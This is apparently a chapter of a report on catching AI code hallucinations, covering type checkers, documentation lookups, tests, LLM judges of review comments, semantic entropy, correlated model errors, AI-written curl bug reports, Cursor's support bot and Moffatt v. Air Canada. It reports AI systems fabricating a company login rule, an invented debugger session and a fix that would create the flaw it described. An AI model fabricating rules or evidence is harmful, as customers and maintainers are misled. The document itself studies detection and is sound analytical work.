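The researchers compared four ways of finding invented features without running the code. The first two were Mypy and Pyright, existing tools that check whether each value has a type that the surrounding code can accept. The third was a grammar the researchers built, a set of rules listing the names and parameters in each library's built-in documentation. The fourth, included as a comparison, was to ask the model o3-mini whether the code would run. The table shows the lowest and highest share of invented features that each method found across the six models.

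| Method | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright was usually the best of the static tools, but its results varied widely. It found 85% of Claude 3's invented features on DS-1000 and only 14% of GPT-3.5's on BigCodeBench.

Even these figures are too high, because a faulty program counts as detected even if the tool's warning concerns something else. The researchers inspected 200 failures from each benchmark by hand. On DS-1000, Mypy or Pyright had flagged 57% of them, but only 38% with a warning about the actual error. The corresponding figures were 23% and 10% on BigCodeBench, and 19% and 4% on Odex.

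The researchers also estimated that static methods could plausibly catch at most 77% of these failures in DS-1000, 70.5% in Odex and 48.5% in BigCodeBench. These upper limits depend on human judgement, but two people labelled a third of the sample and mostly agreed.

Better tools could close part of the gap between current results and the ceiling, mainly by tracking how values change as a program runs. In the data library pandas, for instance, selecting one column of a table gives a different type of object from selecting two, and the two types have different methods. A tool that can't determine which type the program has can't check whether a method exists. The grammar missed `punctuation_pattern` because it checks only calls that begin with the library's name, and this call didn't, since the program had imported `CountVectorizer` by name.

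Static checkers can't catch other failures because the necessary information isn't in the code. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but the type descriptions that Mypy and Pyright rely on don't record how many dimensions a list has. On Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the sampled failures came from ambiguous requests or faulty tests, so many of them weren't hallucinations.

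False alarms are a problem too. When Pyright flagged one of GPT-4's programs on BigCodeBench, the program contained an error only 34% of the time, so a deployer shouldn't block every flagged answer. It could limit the check to warnings about missing modules, missing attributes and unknown parameters, and return those to the model for another attempt.

A second attempt often produces code that runs but is still wrong. When o3-mini repaired GPT-4's failed DS-1000 programs with the help of Pyright's warnings, the share of all programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

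The grammar can also act during generation, by preventing the model from choosing a token that would form an unlisted name. This requires access to the model's weights. On DS-1000, it cut the share of Granite's responses with invented features from 10.4% to 6.7%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. In one task, a model had to draw a horizontal chart and used a parameter that didn't exist. With the grammar in place, it used only real parameters, but the chart still wasn't horizontal.

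### Checking migrated code against the documentation

A narrower tool can be more accurate. *Hallucination Inspector* presents one for Android apps whose Java code must switch from an old function to its replacement. The researchers gave 51 of these migrations to two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B, and specified the new function. Qwen2.5 still hallucinated in 26 migrations and Codestral in 21, usually in the code that prepares the call to the new function.

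In one example, the old code chose a type of audio with a single number. The new function needs an `AudioAttributes` object, which the program assembles with a helper class named `AudioAttributes.Builder`. The model called `setStreamType` on the helper, although that method belongs to an older class. It also used a constant named `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist. (`CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` does.)

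The tool looks up each constant and method in a table built from Android's official specification, which is enough to expose the constant. It checks a chain of calls from left to right. It identifies the class of the first object, checks that the class has the method, and looks up what type of object the method returns. It then checks the next method against that type, which exposes `setStreamType`.

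The tool detected 19 of Qwen2.5's 26 faulty migrations and 19 of Codestral's 21, with no false alarms. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini as a judge on the same task, counting a detection only if its explanation was also right. In Qwen2.5's code, it found 67% of the hallucinations, and 67% of its warnings were correct. In Codestral's, it found 56%, and only 50% of its warnings were correct. A stronger judge might do better, and 51 migrations is a small test, but looking a name up in a list seems better than asking a model whether the name is real.

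Comparing the code with a correct example doesn't work well either. One migration with a hallucination scored 0.96 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a common measure of how similar two programs are. One wrong name barely changes the score, although it can stop the program from compiling.

Most of the errors the tool missed involved arguments of the wrong type or invented methods with the same names as real ones. It also had trouble with callbacks, which are functions the programmer writes for the library to call.

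A Java compiler would have rejected both errors in the audio example. But the tool works on a fragment of code, whereas a compiler needs the rest of the project. The tool is therefore more useful for an assistant that answers questions in a chat window than for an agent that can build the whole app.

A check against documentation can wrongly flag real names as invented if the documentation is incomplete. Programmers could use `torch.Size` from PyTorch's earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that the official documentation didn't list it until July 2024, so a checker relying on that documentation would have flagged it. Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, compiled documentation for 48 interfaces from Stack Overflow posts, and about a third of the information they compiled was missing from the official pages. Where possible,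 a deployer should also check names against the installed library. Python can list what an installed package contains, including the parameters of most functions.

### Compiling and running the code

In languages such as Java and Rust, the compiler checks every call before the program runs, including calls that no test reaches. It would reject `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, the invented Java method from the experiments by Dasu and colleagues. Python has no equivalent step, so a Python project needs a type checker for broad coverage and tests for certainty about the lines they run.

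The test environment must have the same library releases as the real product. Otherwise code can pass with one release and fail with another.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) uses tests to measure version errors. Its 328 Python problems cover changes in 26 libraries. Each problem names the required release, and the tests run the answer with that release installed. The best models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems.

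The researchers then showed each model the error from a simple test and let it try again. On a separate set of hidden tests, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 49% to 63% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 44% to 70%. Current coding agents can do much the same by themselves if the deployer gives them a safe place to run code.

After the second attempt, 77% of GPT-4.1's programs passed the simple test whose error had been given to the model, but only 63% passed the hidden tests. Therefore, at least one in six of the programs that passed the simple test was still wrong.

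Showing a model the error message doesn't always lead it to fix the code. Tufano and colleagues describe a conversation in which ChatGPT called `getElement` on a type that has no such function. When the programmer reported the error, the model apologised and suggested more fixes, several of which also failed. After a few rounds, it returned to a version of the original problem. An agent that fails twice on the same type should get a list of the type's real functions before it tries again.

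Some outdated code runs without an error. In one problem that Misra and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o-mini set the smoothness of a chart with the parameter `bw`. The problem required a release of the plotting library seaborn that had replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` but still accepted the old parameter with a warning. Only a test that checked for `bw` caught the mistake.

The table summarises what each stage is likely to expose.

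| Error | Static analysis of Python | Compiler (Java or Rust) | Running the line | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function or parameter | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real method on the wrong class | If it can work out the class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated parameter that still works | Sometimes | Sometimes, as a warning | At most a warning | Only if it looks for the parameter |
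| Value with the wrong dimensions | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| Real function that does something else | No | No | No | If the expected result is right |

Tests can miss even an invented function if they replace the library with a mock, a stand-in that imitates it. Programmers often do this to avoid contacting a real cloud service. By default, Python's standard mock object accepts any method name, so a call to a function that the service has never offered will pass. Programmers can prevent this by creating the mock from the real class, so that it accepts only that class's methods.

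### When the function is real but the belief is false

Tufano and colleagues give two examples of the error in the table's last row. In one project, GitHub's Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks` instead of `selectChunks`. Both functions existed, and the programmer at first suspected a wrong type. In another case, ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key. The call was valid, but 20 stood for the letter T in that library, so the program responded to the wrong key.

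Errors in calculations can be even less obvious. Suppose a programmer wants the standard deviation of a sample, a measure of how widely its values vary, and the assistant calls NumPy's `std`. The function exists and needs only the list of values. For the eight values 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, the squared differences from the mean add up to 32. By default, NumPy divides 32 by 8 and takes the square root, which gives 2. The usual formula for a sample divides by 7 instead, which gives about 2.14.

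Static analysis doesn't detect this error, and the program runs. A test that checks whether the result is positive will pass, and so will a test whose expected value the assistant copied from the code's own output. To catch the error, someone has to work out the expected value independently, by hand or with a trusted program. This takes longer than looking up a name, so it makes sense to start with the calculations where an error would do the most damage.

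## Unfounded comments in automated code review

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a second model can catch an AI code reviewer's unfounded comments before programmers see them. In one example, a programmer changes a Java program so that it no longer waits while it looks up a user. The AI reviewer comments that the change looks vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in a program's input. It advises cleaning up the user ID before building the query, although the change doesn't build a query.

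A compiler can reject a call to an invented function, but it can't check a review comment written in English. Suppose an automated reviewer warns, without grounds, that a new line of code allows SQL injection. The warning is plausible because SQL injection is a real danger and the line does pass a user ID to another function. The programmer has to open that function to check the warning, which takes longer than reading the comment.

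### Comparing the comment with the change

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues count a comment as hallucinated if it makes at least one claim that the code change doesn't support. The judging model receives only the comment and the change, and scores the comment from 0 (the change supports every claim) to 4 (it supports none of them, or contradicts them). Researchers call such checks reference-free, because they don't need a correct answer for comparison.

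The comments came from RovoDev Code Reviewer, an assistant that more than 4,000 engineers at the software company Atlassian have used. The researchers had it review 97 changes from 14 of the company's internal projects, using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5. Two of three annotators labelled each of the 143 comments, and the third settled disagreements. The annotators judged 32 comments (22%) to be hallucinated.

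The researchers then tried four ways of instructing the judge. In direct assessment, it just gave a score and a short explanation. In the few-shot version, it was first given five scored examples. In the multi-step version, it followed a list of checks, such as finding the lines that support each claim. In the "tree of thoughts" version, it argued both that the comment was sound and that it wasn't, then decided which case had better evidence. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are hallucinated (precision) with the share of hallucinated comments that are flagged (recall).

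| Instructions | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 | Cost per comment, Gemini 3 | Cost per comment, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.82 | 0.75 | $0.009 | $0.004 |
| Few-shot | 0.79 | 0.67 | up to $0.010 | up to $0.005 |
| Multi-step | 0.79 | 0.74 | up to $0.012 | up to $0.007 |
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 | $0.014 | $0.011 |

Cost is no obstacle to checking the comments. RovoDev writes more than 40,000 a month, and Gemini 3 could check 40,000 for $360 with the direct instructions or $560 with the best instructions.

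The accuracy is harder to interpret. The best combination has a reported recall of 0.85, but that is impossible on the 32 hallucinated comments alone, where catching 27 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The published scores are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by the number of each. A judge that passed every comment would then have a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.68. The best judge is clearly better than that, but GPT-5.1 with the few-shot instructions isn't.

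With the tree-of-thoughts instructions, Gemini 3 also barely distinguished the comments that programmers liked from those they disliked. The researchers collected 557 comments that Atlassian's engineers had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Of the comments that Gemini 3 passed, 67% had a thumbs-up, which Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe as good alignment, but so did 66% of all 557 comments. From the published figures, Gemini 3 passed 65% of the comments that engineers liked and about 63% of those they disliked. Engineers may well dislike a comment that is true but trivial, which would make their reactions a poor test of a hallucination detector. Still, the result gives a deployer little reason to expect that the filter will make its engineers happier.

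A judge that sees only the change can also misjudge comments that depend on other code. In the Java example, the function that receives the user ID might build an unsafe query in another file. The warning would then be true, but the judge would still flag it as unfounded. The judge could also accept a comment that fits the visible lines but is false about the rest of the program. Giving the judge the surrounding files should reduce both errors, but each comment would cost more to check.

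The method works best when the change contains the evidence. In another of the paper's examples, a reviewer recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value, as if it were a Java `Optional` (a container that may be empty). But the changed code called `.length()` on the same value, which an `Optional` doesn't allow. The judge pointed this out and gave the comment the worst score. Checking the call against documentation could also have caught this error, but it would not show whether a change builds a query.

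### Asking the same question several times

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one the next time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this inconsistency to detect "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. (NIST uses the word more broadly.) For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

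The method first samples several answers to the same question. It then groups them by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. Finally, it calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, P(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer in that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. A deployer that can't see the model's probabilities can use each group's share of the sampled answers instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

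Suppose a review comment warns that a program will crash because its function `load_settings` returns `None`, Python's empty value, when the settings file is missing. The software turns the claim into a question, "What does `load_settings` do when the file is missing?", and puts it to the model five times along with the code. Three answers state in different words that the function returns `None`. One states that it raises an error, and one that it returns an empty dictionary. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

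SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five differed. A deployer with a limit of 0.8 would hold this comment back. If the two dissenting answers had agreed with each other, the entropy would be 0.67 and the comment would go through. The score measures only the model's uncertainty, so the three answers in the majority could still be right.

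Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, biology and simple maths. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one, indicating more uncertainty, 79% of the time on average. The figure was 69% without grouping, and would be 50% by guessing. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old. According to OATML (2024), the Oxford research group that developed the method, about five samples are plenty, and the procedure takes roughly ten times the computing power of a single answer.

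Grouping answers by meaning can cause errors that matter for software. In one test question, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty. It could make the same mistake with answers such as "version 2" and "version 2.1".

Review comments need the extra step of turning claims into questions. Two sound reviews of the same change may discuss different lines, and without that step their differences would look like uncertainty. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues cite *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) for the finding that uncertainty measures are poor at detecting hallucinated review comments.

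A more basic limit is that repeated sampling can't detect an error the model makes every time. If `load_settings` raises an error, but all five answers are that it returns `None`, the semantic entropy is 0 and the false comment gets the best possible score. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the research.

Models commonly repeat the same mistake when asked the same question again. Those that Spracklen and colleagues tested, for example, often invented the same package name every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 participants from a graduate computing course put each question to a model 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its usual answer was wrong. Current models would get more of these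 questions right, so the 48% is out of date. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, so greater consistency evidently doesn't require greater knowledge. Agreement was still a weak sign of correctness in every comparison Ding made, so it is more useful for deciding what to check first than for approving comments automatically.

### Errors that models share

A deployer might avoid this problem by having a different model do the checking, as HalluJudge does. The second model can catch a mistake that the first makes every time, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

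Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the risk as a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, 8% get past both, even though neither model is less accurate.

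Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 open models from five families, using their internal activity to predict which claims each would accept. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly. The second model's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than who made it.

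More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models from different companies. A model acting as a judge overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

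Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts a number of judges, k, with an average error correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the choice of most of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors are debatable.

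The result was similar for legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which one.

None of these experiments used code review, where the overlap may be larger or smaller. If the reviewer and the judge both mistakenly treat a familiar-looking function as returning an `Optional`, the judge will approve the false comment. The function's definition would show what it actually returns, so a deployer will probably gain more by giving one good judge access to the code than by paying for several more judges.

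A simple test can expose some shared errors even when the deployer doesn't know the right answers. The deployer asks each model separately about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this function closes the file" and "this function does not close the file". A model that accepts both is wrong about one. In an illustration from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The test reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because a model that accepts only the false statement is as consistent as one that accepts only the true statement.

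Different models can also miss the same flaws. In August 2026, two AI security tools, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, found no further problems in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that a third tool then found six confirmed vulnerabilities within days. Fort's company sells that tool, but the case is still a reason not to treat two clean reports as proof that code is safe.

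### False vulnerability reports at curl

curl has also had the opposite problem. For years the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported genuine security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the state of the programme in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Reports arrived about twice a week, and about 20% of them were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written submissions. Only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the maintainers were examining roughly 20 reports for each real flaw.

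Slides from a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), examine one false report. It described a crash that did not happen and attributed it to a function that did not exist. It also included an invented session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, complete with the contents of the processor's registers. A maintainer could have rejected this report quickly by searching for the function's name. A false claim about a real function takes much longer to rule out, because someone has to work out whether an attacker could reach the supposed flaw.

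The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026, but Stenberg wasn't against AI tools in general. In a conference talk around that time, he also described AI tools finding flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

The reports then improved quickly. By April, about 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least matching the 2024 rate, and many of the others described ordinary bugs, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). By October, invented reports had almost disappeared, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI in some way, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026).

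Ending the payments may have discouraged junk submissions, but better tools were probably the main cause. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying can't explain that.

The number of accurate reports created a new burden. About 10 arrived each day at one point in October, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026, and each can take hours or days to assess. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he described the main maintainers as overloaded and announced that the project would handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help.

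A batch from November shows what the newer reports get wrong. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important free software, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

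The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but in 36 of those it had wrongly classified the problem as a vulnerability. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability, since curl had recently become stricter about this and the scanner itself had rated all but one of its findings as low in severity. The completely wrong report was more worrying. It had the facts backwards, and its recommended fix would have introduced the flaw it described. An agent that applies review suggestions automatically could make a deployer's software less safe in this way.

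### Asking for a demonstration

A reproducer is an input or a short program that triggers the reported fault in the real software. The maintainer can run it to check the report instead of having to trust a written explanation. Reproducers were once among the hardest parts of a report to write, but Stenberg says an AI tool can now produce a good one after a prompt or two.

The person or system that receives the report has to run the reproducer, because a model can invent test output as easily as it can invent a function. The false curl report included an invented debugger session that would have looked convincing. The recipient should run the reproducer in an isolated environment, since code from a stranger may be malicious.

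A working reproducer doesn't prove that a fault matters. OSS-Scanner's findings came with reproducers, yet most were not vulnerabilities. For example, a program might crash when its owner gives it a damaged settings file, but that bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can supply the file. Reports should also state who could trigger the fault and what they would gain, and someone who knows the software has to judge those claims.

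Finding faults has become very cheap compared with checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security for an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each finding, assessing them all would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to generate each one.

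A company that deploys a code reviewer can automate some of this work by requiring a failing test with every claim that the code has a bug. For the warning about SQL injection, the test would send a user ID containing a database command and record the queries the program makes. If the command never reaches a query, the software discards the comment before the programmer sees it. The software should also check why a test fails, because a test that calls a nonexistent function will fail whether or not the bug exists.

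Some real bugs are hard to reproduce, such as those that occur only when two operations happen at almost the same moment. The deployer could put comments about these bugs in a separate list, with the relevant lines quoted, instead of discarding them. No failing test can confirm a comment that a function is badly named or hard to follow. A judge that compares such comments with the code is a reasonable filter, and a mistake usually wastes only a minute of the programmer's time.

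## Cursor's support assistant and the rule it invented

In April 2025, an AI support assistant for Cursor, a popular coding tool, explained a fault in the product by citing a company rule that didn't exist. Customers can't check a claim about a company's own rules the way a programmer can check a reported bug by running the code. A Canadian tribunal had already held an airline liable for a similar false answer, but the EU's new product liability rules don't cover most of the losses that such answers cause.

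### The email from "Sam"

Cursor is a code editor with language models built in. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) puts the annual revenue of Anysphere, which sells Cursor, at $100 million. In mid-April, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched machines.

One user asked customer support about the logouts and got an email signed "Sam". eWeek, quoting a Reddit post that has since disappeared, reports that Sam described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature". Sam said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system.

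The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Others soon wrote that they were cancelling their subscriptions, and some complained that the company hadn't told them they were dealing with a machine. Neither Goldman nor the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* gives a number for the cancellations, so the cost to the company is unclear.

Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, then apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. eWeek links the bug to a security update, so Sam's answer was partly right that security was involved, but nobody had intended the logouts. The company also began to label AI replies to support emails.

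### A question that only the company could answer

General knowledge wouldn't have helped Sam, because a model's training data can't include a change that the company made last week. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing applies fully to a fact absent from the model's training data. The guess was natural, since many subscription services limit the number of devices and such a limit would explain the symptom.

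The customer had no good way to check the answer either. No public registry lists companies' rules, so only Cursor could confirm its login rules, and it had apparently just done so. A customer who wrote in again to check might well have reached the same assistant. Cursor issued a correction only after a public complaint.

An invented rule can also hide a bug from the company. Customers who believe the logouts are deliberate have no reason to keep reporting them, so engineers may hear about the bug later than they would have with no support assistant.

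Sam apparently had no current statement of the login rules to work from. Policy pages seldom mention rules a company doesn't have, and a page that never mentions device limits doesn't contradict an invented limit. A deployer should therefore write down permissions ("you may use your subscription on several machines") as well as restrictions, with a date on each. The assistant also needs a list of recent changes and known faults, since no policy page would have mentioned the update.

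Even that wouldn't have explained the logouts, because Truell's team was still looking for the cause. The best available answer was that no rule limited customers to one machine, that the cause was unknown, and that an engineer would look into it. Sam could give that answer only if the company allowed it to leave a question unresolved.

A deployer could start by instructing the assistant to state a rule only when a supplied document contains it. A groundedness check could enforce this instruction if the deployer withholds unsupported answers. If the check runs only when the search finds a relevant document, it will miss rules that the assistant invents when the search finds none.

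### What the tribunal decided in Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied within a week.

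Air Canada refused, because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, or causing a loss by carelessly making an untrue or misleading statement. A claimant has to prove five things. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary Cursor customer who believed Sam and bought a second subscription for a laptop.

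| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | The Cursor customer |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, as a business serving a consumer | Probably, if a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | Yes | Yes, as the company admitted |
| The company was careless | Yes, it took no reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy | Depends on what checks it had |
| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Yes | Probably, with nothing to compare it with |
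| Relying on it caused a loss | Yes, part of the fare | Yes, the second subscription |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

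The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. This seems right, and it matters to any deployer that relies on a documentation link to make up for a wrong answer.

Moffatt won 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, including taxes and charges. The tribunal made two arithmetic errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

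Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The reasoning doesn't depend on how the text was produced, because Rivers asked whether the airline had taken care over the information it gave customers on its website.

### How far the decision reaches

The order can be enforced like a court's, but the decision doesn't bind courts in British Columbia or anywhere else. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many similar cases. Business Law Today acknowledges that it isn't a court decision and treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

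Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. A company with a clear contract and records of how it tested its chatbot would have a better chance of defending itself.

The reasoning is strongest for a company's statements about its own product, such as Sam's. It would be harder to extend to a coding assistant's false statement about somebody else's library, because the programmer can often run the code before relying on it, and the assistant's maker doesn't control the library as an airline controls its fares. Many users of coding assistants are also businesses, whose contracts may limit what they can claim. A court might still find the maker careless if the maker knew of a recurring error and did nothing.

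### What the EU's product liability rules cover

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't require this of a person injured by a defective product. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must also write it into national law by that date, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

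The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use online. A company that sells software under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if it had another company build it. If a defective component made by another company causes the harm, the injured person can claim from either company. A deployer therefore can't just refer the customer to the firm that trained the model.

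Information, however, doesn't count as a product under the directive, whose preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and the "mere source code" of software. A support assistant is software, but a false sentence in its reply looks a lot like information, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The case is clearer when a coding agent itself deletes files, because the preamble expressly mentions damage that software causes through its execution.

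Even if a court finds an assistant defective, for example because it recommended a reset that wiped a customer's disk, the customer can recover damages only if the loss is of a kind the law compensates.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Family photos with no backup | Yes |
| Family photos that the customer can restore at no cost | Usually not, since there may be no material loss |
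| A freelancer's project files | No, because the freelancer uses them for work |
| A damaged laptop used both at home and for work | Yes |
| A damaged server used only for business | No |
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Money or working time, with no other damage | No |

Under the directive, people can claim for their own losses, but companies cannot. Moffatt, who lost only money, could not have claimed under it, and neither could a Cursor customer who paid for a second subscription. The directive also excludes most of the damage that false technical answers do at work. ActuIA contrasts it with a warning the bank JPMorgan Chase gave on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses themselves.

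People can still sue under national rules on contracts or negligence, which the directive leaves in place. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies involved in one AI product. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules. For now, an EU customer with a claim like Moffatt's depends on the law of their own country.

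### What labels and disclaimers do

A label identifies a reply as machine-written, and a disclaimer warns that it may be wrong. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose AI interactions. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Enforcement began the same day, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). A company that sent EU customers unlabelled AI emails signed "Sam" would now probably be breaking the law.

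Honesty is a good enough reason to label AI replies, and the anger at Cursor was partly about the assistant's human name, Sam. But because the label appears on every AI reply, it doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants in the Purdue study usually recognised ChatGPT's answers but still accepted many of the wrong ones. Even a customer who distrusted a labelled email from Sam would not have known whether Cursor allowed a second machine.

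The legal effect of a disclaimer is less certain. A prominent warning beside Air Canada's chatbot might have made it less reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer, and Rivers left open whether a contract term could have protected the airline. But Rivers objected that customers shouldn't have to check the answer elsewhere on the site, and that objection would apply to a warning telling them to do so.

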